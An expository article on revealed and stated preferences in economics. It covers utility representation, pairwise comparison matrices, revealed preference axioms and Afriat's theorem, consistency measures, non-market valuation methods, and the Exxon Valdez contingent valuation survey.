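# Revealed and stated preferences, and how pairwise comparison matrices turn them into a utility function

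## Preferences, choices and comparison matrices

Economists learn what people want by watching what they choose, which gives evidence of revealed preference, or by asking them, which gives evidence of stated preference. A researcher can break either kind of evidence into comparisons of two items at a time and arrange them in a square table called a pairwise comparison matrix. The usual aim is to turn the table into a utility function, which gives each item a number, with higher numbers for preferred items. Psychologists and decision theorists also use these tables, and much of the theory concerns what the numbers mean and when they exist.

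In *Why consumers fail to put their money where their mouth is*, Friberg and Sanctuary (2021) compared three years of coffee purchases by Swedish households with the same households' survey answers. Even those who said they tried hard to buy organic products bought mostly conventional coffee.

Her answer is a stated preference, which is one that someone reports in reply to a question. Her purchases are evidence of a revealed preference, which an observer infers from what someone actually chose when other options were available. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) distinguishes the two by whether the situation is real or hypothetical, not by whether the person chooses or talks. If a survey showed her pictures of two packets and she ticked the one she would buy, that would still be a stated preference, because the purchase is hypothetical.

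Friberg and Sanctuary attribute the mismatch to brand and price. The most committed households wanted organic coffee, but their preferred brand did not offer it. Price was the main deterrent for households with a milder wish to buy organic. The shopper's answer and her purchase therefore came from different comparisons. On the questionnaire, she compared organic with conventional coffee, with nothing else specified. In the shop, she compared a packet of her usual brand with an organic packet from another brand, perhaps at a higher price. She can hold both preferences without contradiction, so the mismatch need not mean that she was fooling herself or the researchers.

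Hawkins (2025), in *Stating the revealed preferences of choice*, makes a similar point about housing. If a city offers mostly detached houses, an analyst can't infer much about whether the households that buy them would have preferred something else. Hawkins therefore objects to treating revealed preference as a "gold standard", while granting that people can say anything they want in a survey.

Two acts by the same person can also suggest different preferences, even when neither is a survey answer. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) had participants pick a snack and then vote on a proposal to ban snacks made with eggs from caged hens. In the control group, about 80% of those who had picked a caged-egg snack voted for the ban. A vote is hard to classify as a revealed or stated preference because it is an act, but it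 sets a rule for everyone, while picking a snack determines only what one person eats.

### "Implicit" and "explicit"

Some writers use "implicit" to mean roughly "revealed" and "explicit" to mean "stated". *Drift* (2025), a paper on fitting chatbots to individual users, uses "explicit" for preferences that users describe in writing and "implicit" for those that people find hard to put into words. Psychologists instead call an attitude implicit if it operates outside conscious attention, and explicit if a person states or reveals it deliberately. By that definition, a carefully considered purchase is explicit, although it is also a revealed preference.

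The difference between implicit attitudes and revealed preferences shows in how researchers measure them. In *Socio-demographics, implicit attitudes, explicit attitudes, and sustainable consumption in supermarket shopping*, Panzone, Hilton and colleagues (2016) measured supermarket customers' implicit attitudes with an Implicit Association Test, which infers associations from response times, their explicit attitudes with rating scales, and their purchases with loyalty card data. Cunningham and de Quidt (2022), in *Implicit Preferences*, use "implicit" in a formal sense that differs from both. They define an implicit preference for an attribute as one whose influence on decisions grows as that attribute is mixed with others.

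### When preferences fit on a list of numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences, which compare items, from notions like "good" or "desired", which evaluate one item alone. For example, "she prefers coffee to tea" expresses a preference, but "she likes coffee" does not. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a person's preferences as her answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of items x and y, she answers that she prefers x, prefers y, or regards the two as equally desirable. She cannot indicate how strongly she prefers one item to the other.

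Economists usually put two conditions on the answers. Preferences are complete if the person has a reply for every pair, with "equally desirable" counting as a reply. They are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. (The full condition covers ties as well: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.)

How demanding completeness is depends on what we mean by a preference. If preferences are just choices, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, completeness is almost guaranteed, since a person who faces two options will end up with one of them. But if preferences are judgments, a person may have no preference between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Someone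 could reasonably decline to rank these. A survey that forced an answer would record a preference the person does not hold, and so would an observer who saw them pick one under pressure.

For a finite set of items, a utility function exists if and only if preferences are complete and transitive. The "only if" direction is easy to prove. If every item has a number and a person prefers the item with the higher number, her preferences are complete because any two numbers can be compared, and transitive because "greater than" is transitive.

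For the other direction, Osborne and Rubinstein assign the numbers in stages, starting from complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of items. Some item must be at the bottom, meaning that every other item is at least as good. If there were no such item, one could always step from an item to a worse one, and because the set is finite, the steps would eventually return to an item already passed. Transitivity rules out such a cycle. The bottom item gets the number 1, as do any items tied with it, and these are set aside. The bottom of the remaining items gets 2, and so on until none are left. The resulting numbers rank the items just as the person does.

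No utility function can represent preferences that contain a cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the function would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because u(A) cannot be greater than itself.

### What the numbers mean

Utility numbers come in three strengths, and they differ in how much one may change the numbers without losing information.

Ordinal utility, the weakest kind, represents only the order of preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent this order, and 1, 2 and 100 do so equally well. Answers to the question "which do you prefer?" establish only this order. Averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. If four items have ordinal utilities 0, 2, 4 and 5, the middle two average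 3 and the outer two average 2.5, so the middle pair looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the same order but raises the outer pair's average to 5, so that pair now looks better.

With interval utility, the relative sizes of differences are also meaningful. The classic way to measure it is to offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, then adjust the probability until she is indifferent. Suppose this happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, and she values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, and setting Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5 would give Bangkok 4. On both scales, the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and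 Cardiff. But Cardiff has 4/3 of Bangkok's utility on the first scale and 5/4 on the second, so the ratio of their utilities doesn't show how many times as good Cardiff is.

Utility differences can also be measured without lotteries. Caradonna (2022) studies experiments that measure how intensely people prefer one alternative to another, and shows that for a wide range of models these measurements can be interpreted as differences in utility.

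Ratio utility is the strongest kind, and on its scale "three times as good" does have a meaning. The scale has a natural zero, so the only change allowed is to multiply every number by the same positive constant. Length is measured on such a scale, since 12 metres is twice 6 metres and the ratio is the same in feet. To measure ratio utility, a researcher asks people for judgments of the form "A is worth three times as much as B". People will usually give one, but it is less clear whether they have a zero in mind when they do. For a holiday, zero could be staying at home, or a holiday so dull that one would not mind missing it. A researcher who treats the answers as ratios assumes that people do have a zero in mind.

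The same doubt applies to some questions that never mention ratios. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), participants stated their preferences by dividing ten coins among kinds of news content. A participant who gave six coins to one kind and three to another might have meant only that they preferred the first, not that they preferred it twice as much.

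### Three matrices for the same three cities

In every pairwise comparison matrix the entry in row i and column j records how item i compares with item j. The simplest version has a 1 where the person prefers the row item and a 0 where she prefers the column item:

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam** | – | 0 | 0 |
| **Bangkok** | 1 | – | 0 |
| **Cardiff** | 1 | 1 | – |

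Filling this table takes one choice per pair, real or hypothetical. In practice, questionnaires fill it more easily than records of real choices, which tend to leave gaps. A shopper who takes one coffee from a shelf of twenty reveals something about how it compares with each of the other nineteen, but nothing about how those nineteen compare with each other. An experimenter can avoid these gaps by having people choose from every pair in turn.

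When the same pairs come up again and again, the entries become counts of how often the row item won. The counts below are those of a worked example in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), which concerns unnamed test conditions such as differently processed versions of an image. The three cities take their place:

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
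|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Bangkok** | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| **Cardiff** | 30 | 23 | 0 |

Each pair came up thirty times. Bangkok beat Amsterdam in 27 of them, a share of 0.9, while Cardiff beat Bangkok in 23, a share of about 0.77. The order is the same as before, but the counts also show that the second contest was closer. The table does not show whether thirty people chose once each or one person chose thirty times, which would mean different things about preference. Counts usually come from repeated choices, either real purchases or selections in a laboratory. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) works with the same kind of table and describes it in sporting terms, as wins and matches.

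The last version holds ratio judgments:

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam** | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **Bangkok** | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Cardiff** | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Here the traveller judges Bangkok three times as good as Amsterdam, Cardiff twice as good as Bangkok, and Cardiff six times as good as Amsterdam. Csató and Bozóki (2026), in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, define a pairwise comparison matrix as one in which every entry is positive and entries that mirror each other across the diagonal are reciprocals, so a 3 in one place means a 1/3 in the other. The respondent therefore needs to judge each pair only once.

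Nearly all pairwise comparison matrices record stated preferences, because a purchase shows that someone chose Cardiff over Bangkok, but not that she liked it twice as much. In *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices*, Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues collected matrices from 227 students in Budapest. The students saw pairs of summer houses, said which they liked more, and then gave a number for how much more. They also compared the sizes of countries on an invented map, giving a 1.3 when one country looked 30% larger than another.

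### More comparisons than numbers

The traveller's ratios agree with one another because three times two is six. Csató and Bozóki call a matrix consistent when, for any alternatives A, B and C, the judgment of A against C equals the judgment of A against B times that of B against C. A person's answers may not meet this condition. If the traveller had called Cardiff only four times as good as Amsterdam, no three utilities would reproduce all three of her judgments.

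The more items there are, the more room there is for judgments to contradict each other. Among n items there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so three items give three comparisons, eight give 28 and nine give 36. A utility function has only n numbers, and one of them just fixes the scale. With eight items, seven well-chosen ratio judgments therefore determine all the utilities, and each of the other 21 could contradict them.

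Plain choices can be just as contradictory. Three items allow eight patterns of 0s and 1s, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Nine items allow 2³⁶ patterns, about 69 billion, of which only 362,880 are rankings. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would produce a ranking about once in 190,000 attempts.

People's choices are far more consistent than coin flips, but few people avoid contradiction altogether. Osborne and Rubinstein asked respondents to an online questionnaire to compare all 36 pairs of nine holiday packages, and only 15% of about 1,300 responses were fully transitive. The median participant was inconsistent on six of the 84 triads (sets of three packages and the three comparisons among them). A quarter of participants violated transitivity on a triad in which two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris, with the price, food and hotel listed in a different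 order.

Consistency also depends on the kind of question. Bozóki and colleagues had the same students compare summer houses and the sizes of countries, using the same sort of arithmetic. On the standard index of inconsistency, the students were roughly ten times as inconsistent about the houses. A utility function fitted to judgments like those about the houses cannot match all of them, and which ones it misses depends on the fitting method.

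## What observed choices can reveal

Purchases can also reveal preferences that nobody asked the shopper to state. If she spends €10 on one basket of goods when another would have cost €8, an economist can record that she preferred the first. In 1938 Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on records like this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he wanted to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

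Samuelson objected to the way economists reasoned about tastes. They assumed, for example, that the more tea a person gives up, the more coffee she needs in return for each further cup. He asked what reason there was to believe this, other than that it leads to plausible patterns of demand. If that were the only reason, using the assumption to explain demand would be circular.

### The weak, strong and generalised axioms

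Economists call basket A "revealed preferred" to basket B if a person bought A when B cost no more. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules out two purchases directly contradicting each other. If someone buys A when she could have afforded B, she must not buy B another time when she could have afforded A.

Suppose a shopper buys only tea and coffee. One week tea costs €1 a packet and coffee €2, and she spends €10 on basket A, which holds two packets of tea and four of coffee. Basket B, with four of tea and two of coffee, would have cost €8. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends €10 on basket B when basket A would have cost €8. In both weeks she bought more of the more expensive drink. Each basket is revealed preferred to the other, so her choices violate the weak axiom.

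Longer contradictions can escape the weak axiom. Suppose another shopper has €2 a week and buys one packet of something to drink. The table gives the prices she faced, with her purchase in bold:

| | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Week 1** | **€2** | €1 | €3 |
| **Week 2** | €3 | **€2** | €1 |
| **Week 3** | €1 | €3 | **€2** |

Over three weeks, a shopper reveals a preference for coffee over tea, then for tea over cocoa, then for cocoa over coffee. No two of these purchases contradict each other. For example, she could not afford cocoa in the week she bought coffee, so only the third week compares those two. But the three purchases together form a cycle, so no utility function fits them.

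Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace how later economists dealt with this. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced the strong axiom, which rules out cycles of any length. Crawford and Tian (2026) point out in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that the weak axiom is enough when there are only two goods, so the strong axiom matters only when there are at least three.

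The strong axiom, however, does not allow for ties. Suppose tea and coffee both cost €1 a packet, and a shopper with €6 buys three packets of each one week, then two of tea and four of coffee the next. She could have bought either basket in both weeks, so each is revealed preferred to the other, which violates the axiom even though she may like the two baskets equally. The axiom suits a person who has a single best basket for every budget, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

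The generalised axiom, which most tests now use, allows such ties. It rules out a cycle only if, in at least one of its choices, the basket passed over was cheaper than the one bought. A shopper who passes over a cheaper basket could have bought it and had money left for something extra. If she always wants a little more, she must strictly prefer what she bought.

### What Afriat's theorem guarantees

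Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that an observer knows what a person would buy at every possible combination of prices and income, but real records contain only some of these purchases. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of prices and purchases satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits it. A utility function fits the list if each basket bought has at least as much utility as any other basket the person could have afforded.

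A "well-behaved" function is continuous, increases with the amount of any good, and is concave, which means that the utility of a mixture of two baskets is at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities. Some condition like this is necessary because, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a function that gave every basket the same number would otherwise fit any purchases.

The proof looks for two numbers for each purchase t: a utility u(t), and a positive number λ(t) that represents the value of an extra euro at that moment. For every pair of purchases s and t, they must satisfy

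u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at the prices of t).

In the tea and coffee example, the basket she passed over was €2 cheaper each time, so the conditions are u(B) ≤ u(A) − 2λ(A) and u(A) ≤ u(B) − 2λ(B). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ(A) + λ(B)), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no utility function fits her purchases.

Now suppose she had bought B in the first week and A in the second. She would have spent €8 each time, and the other basket would have cost €10. The two conditions become u(A) ≤ u(B) + 2λ(B) and u(B) ≤ u(A) + 2λ(A). Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies them. Afriat's construction then gives a basket with t packets of tea and c packets of coffee a utility equal to the smaller of t + 2c − 8 and 2t + c − 8. The basket she bought each week has a utility of 0, and no basket she could have afforded that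 week with €8 has a higher one.

The conditions also hold if u(A) is 1 and u(B) is 0, or the reverse. Her purchases are consistent with preferring A, preferring B or liking them equally, because she never chose one when she could have afforded the other. The theorem guarantees at least one utility function, but there are usually many, and they can give different rankings of baskets that the records do not compare.

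The theorem also shows that if any utility function fits a person's purchases and the person always wants a little more, then a continuous, increasing and concave one fits them too. Demuynck and Hjertstrand conclude that no set of purchases at ordinary fixed prices could test whether a person's utility has these three properties.

### Measuring the size of a violation

A single inconsistent choice in two years of shopping is enough to violate the generalised axiom. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index, which measures how far a shopper's choices are from satisfying it. Suppose an analyst counts a basket as passed over only if it would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. At e = 1 this is the ordinary test. Lowering e discards comparisons, starting with baskets that would have cost nearly as much as the shopper spent. Afriat's index is the highest e at which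 the remaining comparisons satisfy the axiom.

In the tea and coffee example, each basket passed over would have cost 8/10 of what the shopper spent, so the contradiction persists for every e above 0.8. At 0.8 the two baskets count as tied, which the generalised axiom allows, so her index is 0.8. Economists usually take this to mean that her purchases are consistent with utility maximisation if we allow her to waste up to 20% of her budget.

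A change of taste from coffee to tea between the two weeks would explain her purchases equally well. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) favours describing violations as waste because an observer can calculate waste from prices and quantities but cannot observe tastes. That is a good reason to measure waste, but it does not show that her tastes stayed the same.

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) measures how much money a trader could extract from the shopper. The trader buys basket A for €8 at the second week's prices and sells it to her for €10 at the first week's. The trader also buys basket B for €8 at the first week's prices and sells it to her for €10 at the second week's. The profit is €4 on her spending of €20, so the money pump index is 20%.

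The two measures can disagree, because a cycle with one close comparison scores high on Afriat's index even if a trader could make a lot of money from it. Suppose the second week's prices had been €1.75 for tea and €1.50 for coffee. Basket B would still have cost the shopper €10, but basket A would have cost €9.50. Discarding that close comparison would remove the contradiction, so Afriat's index would rise to 0.95. The trader would still make €2 on one basket and €0.50 on the other, a total of 12.5% of her spending. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases with an Afriat index of 1 in which the trader could take nearly all of the shopper's money.

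### How consistent people are

The share of people who pass a test is easier to interpret when we know how many would pass by luck. Suppose someone has €10 to spend at each of the two sets of prices in the tea and coffee example, and divides it at random, with every split equally likely. She violates the axioms only if she spends less than a third of the money on the cheaper drink both times, which has a one in nine chance of happening. Two purchases are therefore a very weak test, since random choices would pass it eight times in nine.

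*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) used a much harder one. The researchers recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue and a red account. The computer picked one of the two at random, and only the points in that account counted. The rate at which participants could trade blue points for red changed from round to round, so each round worked like a shopping budget with new prices. At the end, the researchers paid each participant for one randomly chosen round.

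About 23% of participants never violated the generalised axiom, and 45% scored above 0.95 on Afriat's index. The average score was 0.881. Choi and colleagues compared these scores with those of 25,000 simulated participants who chose at random. Every simulated participant violated the axiom, and their average score was 0.659. Satisfying the axiom is therefore good evidence that someone was not choosing at random.

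A high score is weaker evidence that someone chose well. A participant who put everything in the blue account every time would score a perfect 1, because those choices are consistent with caring only about blue points. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever red offered more points than blue, the participant could have had more points at the same odds by choosing red. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's data with the two accounts swapped. This lowered the average score to 0.733.

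The researchers nevertheless think the scores capture a general ability to make decisions. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, and the association changed little when they controlled for things like past income and education. But this is a correlation, and factors they did not measure may cause both wealth and consistency.

Grocery records show how people choose outside an experiment. Echenique and colleagues used checkout data on 494 households from four stores in an American city between 1991 and 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 violated the generalised axiom. Most violations were small. A money pump would typically have taken about 6% of a household's food spending, or roughly $13 a month. The data recorded shelf prices, but some households paid less by using coupons. A statistical test could not rule out that errors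 of this kind explained all the violations, although the test favoured that result.

There are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles among 26 purchases, so Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four purchases. They probably missed few households with inconsistent choices, because 395 of the 396 households already had a contradiction between two purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, also finds most violations in cycles of two or three.

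When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their spending at random, only three or four of the 494 violated the axiom, far fewer than among the real households. This seems odd at first, because random choice always failed in the Dutch experiment.

The number of goods explains this. A shopper contradicts herself only if she tilts her spending on each occasion towards goods that are cheaper on the other, as the tea and coffee shopper did. Random spending on two goods often tilts that way, but random spending on the 375 goods in the grocery data is spread so thinly that the tilts nearly cancel out. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible behaviour that violates the generalised axiom shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. In their simulations with realistic grocery prices, more than 90% of random behaviour passed with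 ten purchases and nine goods. With fifty purchases, the share that passed reached 95% by twenty goods.

Real households probably fail more often than random choosers because they buy a lot of a few brands. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random choice is a poor stand-in for irrational choice, since it can look much like rational choice. Their result also means that we learn almost nothing when a household passes a test with hundreds of goods. A failure is more informative, provided the prices are correct.

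Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared the two settings using 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They examined 24 months of the customers' meat and vegetable purchases and gave them an experiment with 22 budgets, similar to the Dutch one. With only two categories of goods, both tests were hard to pass by luck. When choices were simulated at random, 1.5% of scores were above 0.9 in the experiment and 6.2% were above 0.9 for the supermarket.

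The average score on Afriat's index was almost the same in both settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but individual customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. The researchers then shuffled each person's spending shares among her own budgets. Actual choices were more consistent than nearly all the shuffled versions for 77% of people in the experiment and 23% in the supermarket.

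This counts against the idea that consistency scores measure one general ability. Skill with abstract budgets may still help people manage their savings, which would fit the Dutch results, but do little for how they buy vegetables. Low scores in the supermarket also may not reflect mistakes. Chen and colleagues found signs that customers' tastes differed between spring and winter, and a person whose tastes change with the seasons can violate the axioms while getting what she wants each time.

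### From choices to money values

Economists also use choices to estimate willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get something. This is easiest for goods with a price, but economists can also do it for some goods that nobody sells directly.

The travel-cost method treats the cost of a journey as the price of visiting a place. The economist Harold Hotelling suggested it to the US National Park Service in 1947. Suppose entry to a park is free and people make three trips a year if the journey costs €10, two if it costs €20, one if it costs €30, and none if it costs €40. If people in different towns have the same tastes, someone who lives €10 away values her first trip at €30 or more, her second at €20 or more and her third at €10 or more. Her trips are worth at least €60 and cost her €30, so the park gives her a benefit of at least €30 a year. The estimate will be wrong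 if keen walkers choose to live near the park.

House prices can reveal how much buyers value things like quiet. If two houses are alike except that one stands on a noisy road and sells for €10,000 less, the difference indicates what buyers will pay to avoid the noise. Real houses differ in many ways at once, so economists use statistical models to separate the effect of each feature, a method called hedonic valuation. It works only if buyers know about the noise and the model accounts for other differences between the two streets.

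The same approach applies to wages for risky jobs. Suppose workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year in return for €1,000 more pay. Among 10,000 such workers, we would expect one death a year from the extra risk, and together they receive €10 million in extra pay. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It adds up payments for small risks spread over many people, so it does not measure what any one of them would accept in exchange for certain death. If the workers underestimate the danger or have no other job to go to, the figure does not show what safety is worth to them.

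All three methods work only if people's behaviour varies with the thing being valued. A person may care that a remote wetland survives even though she will never visit it and it affects neither the price of her house nor her wage. She behaves like someone who does not care whether it survives. To tell the two people apart, a researcher has to ask them, which is one reason for survey valuation.

### Does choice reveal preference?

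Critics of using purchases as evidence of shoppers' preferences argue that choices also depend on other factors, and that an observer who sees only the choice cannot separate those factors from preferences.

A man who leaves his umbrella at home may not mind getting wet, or he may believe it will stay dry. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices result from preferences and beliefs together, so we cannot infer a person's preferences from their choices without knowing what they believe.

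People can also follow rules that go against their own preferences. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen discusses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. If both stay silent because they follow a moral code, an observer might conclude that each cares about the other's sentence. Sen points out that each may care only about his own, and be acting as if he had preferences he does not have.

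Defaults cause a different problem. Far more employees save in a workplace pension when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up, even if they are equally free to decline in both cases. Many would evidently save under the first rule but not under the second. At most one of these outcomes can match a settled preference about saving.

In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They expect the two to differ most when people choose passively, when the options are complex, unfamiliar or marketed by firms, and when the costs and benefits arrive at different times. Choosing a pension meets most of these conditions, but buying one's usual coffee meets few, so the critics' case against inferring interests from choices is much weaker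 for coffee.

Testing for consistency does not solve the problem, because habits and mistakes can be consistent too. The participant who always chose the blue account would satisfy every axiom. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may adopt simple rules to cope with a complex task, and that the preferences revealed this way may not be their true ones.

One reply is that the theory doesn't depend on true preferences in this sense. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that a utility function is a compact description of what people choose. On their view, someone maximises utility if her choices fit a certain pattern, whatever goes on in her head. Evidence that she chose out of habit is then no objection to the theory, as long as her choices fit the pattern.

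Beliefs are harder to set aside, because they affect what a person thinks she is choosing. Someone who picks up decaffeinated coffee by mistake thinks she has chosen ordinary coffee. The philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts this in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She argues that economists may need to refer to beliefs when they describe the options, but can still treat a preference as a pattern in choices among options described this way.

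Many economists use the word "preference" more broadly than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely did not follow Samuelson in defining preferences by choices, and he may later have changed his mind. A psychological interpretation of preference now seems to dominate in economics. Philosophers still disagree about whether economists mean the everyday notion of preference or a technical one.

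Observed choices are enough if we only want to describe behaviour. An economist can test whether purchases fit a utility function, summarise them with one, and predict how much less coffee people will buy if a tax raises its price, without knowing whether they buy it from love or habit. The prediction requires the pattern of choices to last. A utility function fitted to pension choices under automatic enrolment may predict badly once employees have to sign up.

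The reply does not apply to conclusions about what is good for people. Gul and Pesendorfer use "welfare" to mean what people choose, so a policy that raises welfare in their sense need not make anyone happier or healthier. Yet governments use house prices and wages to decide how much to spend on quieter roads and safer workplaces, on the grounds that people will be better off. It therefore matters whether the buyers noticed the noise and the workers knew the risks.

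## What survey answers can reveal

If house buyers don't notice the noise from a road, the prices they pay won't show how much they value quiet. In a survey, a researcher can describe the noise before asking how much people value quiet. Surveys can also cover things that nobody buys, such as the survival of a remote wetland. Economists use the term "passive-use value" for the value people place on something they never use.

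Companies use surveys to study products that don't exist yet, because there are no sales to examine. Surveys are also useful for products already on sale, because some attributes always appear together in shops. If every organic coffee is expensive and comes from an unfamiliar brand, sales figures can't show whether the price or the brand puts shoppers off. In a survey, a researcher can offer shoppers an organic version of their usual brand at the usual price.

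### Five kinds of question

| Format | Sample question |
|---|---|
| **Contingent valuation** | Would you vote for a programme to protect the wetland if it cost your household a single tax payment of €20? |
| **Discrete choice experiment** | Would you buy organic coffee from your usual brand at €5, ordinary coffee from the same brand at €4, or neither? |
| **Ranking** | Please put these four coffees in order, starting with your favourite. |
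| **Best-worst choice** | Which of these four coffees do you like most, and which do you like least? |
| **Graded comparison** | Which of these two coffees do you prefer, and is it slightly, moderately or much better? |

In contingent valuation, a "yes" at €20 shows only that the respondent would pay at least €20. Researchers therefore divide respondents into groups at random and quote each group a different price. Suppose 80% say yes at €10, 50% at €20 and 20% at €40. The median willingness to pay is €20. For a cautious estimate of the average, we can count 20% of people as willing to pay €40, 30% as willing to pay €20, 30% as willing to pay €10 and the rest as willing to pay nothing, which gives €17. The method produces a monetary value for the group, but not for any one respondent.

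A guide by the marine research project MARBEFES (2026) explains that contingent valuation treats a good such as a beach as a whole, while a discrete choice experiment treats it as a bundle of attributes. Respondents in a choice experiment usually answer several questions in which the attributes and prices vary. Each answer reveals only which option they prefer, but a statistical model can combine the answers into utilities on an interval scale. Researchers can use the prices to convert these utilities into money. If respondents split evenly between organic coffee at €5 and ordinary coffee at €4, the typical respondent values the organic label at about €1.

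*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) advises researchers to choose between the two methods based partly on how people think about the good being valued. If someone sees a landscape as a whole, a list of its attributes may miss part of what she values. Long lists also encourage people to take shortcuts, such as ignoring some attributes.

A respondent who ranks four coffees gives her preference for all six pairs. But a ranking can't contain a cycle, so it hides any contradictions she would have shown when comparing the pairs one at a time. It also doesn't show how much more she likes one coffee than another, or whether she would buy any of them. If she picks only the best and worst of the four, her answer gives her preference for every pair except the middle two.

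Graded comparisons also record how strong a preference is. In 1952 the statistician Henry Scheffé analysed answers on a seven-point scale, from a strong preference for one item to a strong preference for the other, with "no preference" in the middle. Scoring "slightly", "moderately" and "strongly" as 1, 2 and 3 assumes equal steps between them, which respondents may not have intended. Ratio judgments avoid that assumption only if respondents have a meaningful zero in mind.

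### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Fishermen could calculate their losses from the size of their catch and the price of fish. Most Americans would never visit the area, so if they cared about the damage, their spending did not show it. A federal appeals court ruled the same year that claims for environmental damage could include lost passive-use value, the value people place on a resource they don't use themselves. The state of Alaska commissioned a survey to measure it.

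*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey about the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The researchers spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a national sample of households and spent almost half of each 40-minute interview describing the spill and a programme that would prevent another like it. Respondents said whether they would vote for the programme if it cost their household a given amount in a one-time tax, and they could change their vote later in the interview.

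The researchers asked how much people would pay to prevent a future spill. In principle, they should have asked how much compensation people would accept for the damage already done, but people tend to demand unrealistically large sums in compensation. When the researchers were unsure about other details, they also chose the option likely to produce a lower figure. For example, they didn't show respondents pictures of oiled birds, and they counted "don't know" as a vote against.

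*A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992), the original report to Alaska's attorney general, estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid another spill like the Exxon Valdez. That is only about $30 per household, but it is far more than an estimate of $4 million for the recreation lost in Prince William Sound. Exxon settled the claim in 1991, so the survey was never tested at trial. Accounts differ on whether it influenced the settlement.

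### The Arrow–Solow panel

Consultants for Exxon assembled evidence that surveys could not reliably measure passive-use value. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the rules for oil-spill claims, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to assess this use of surveys.

*Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) sets demanding conditions for a reliable survey. Researchers should draw a random sample and preferably interview people face to face. They should describe the programme accurately, ask for a yes-or-no vote on paying a stated sum, and then ask respondents to explain their votes. They should also remind people that similar places remain undamaged and that paying would leave them less money for other things. The panel would judge a survey unreliable if too many people refused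 to take part, if respondents did not understand or believe what they were told, or if their answers varied too little with the amount of damage.

The panel concluded that surveys meeting these conditions could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process", but it did not mean that a court should simply award the estimated sum. It expected surveys to overstate what people would actually pay, and it put the burden of proof on those who design them. Still, it rejected the view that the answers contain no useful information.

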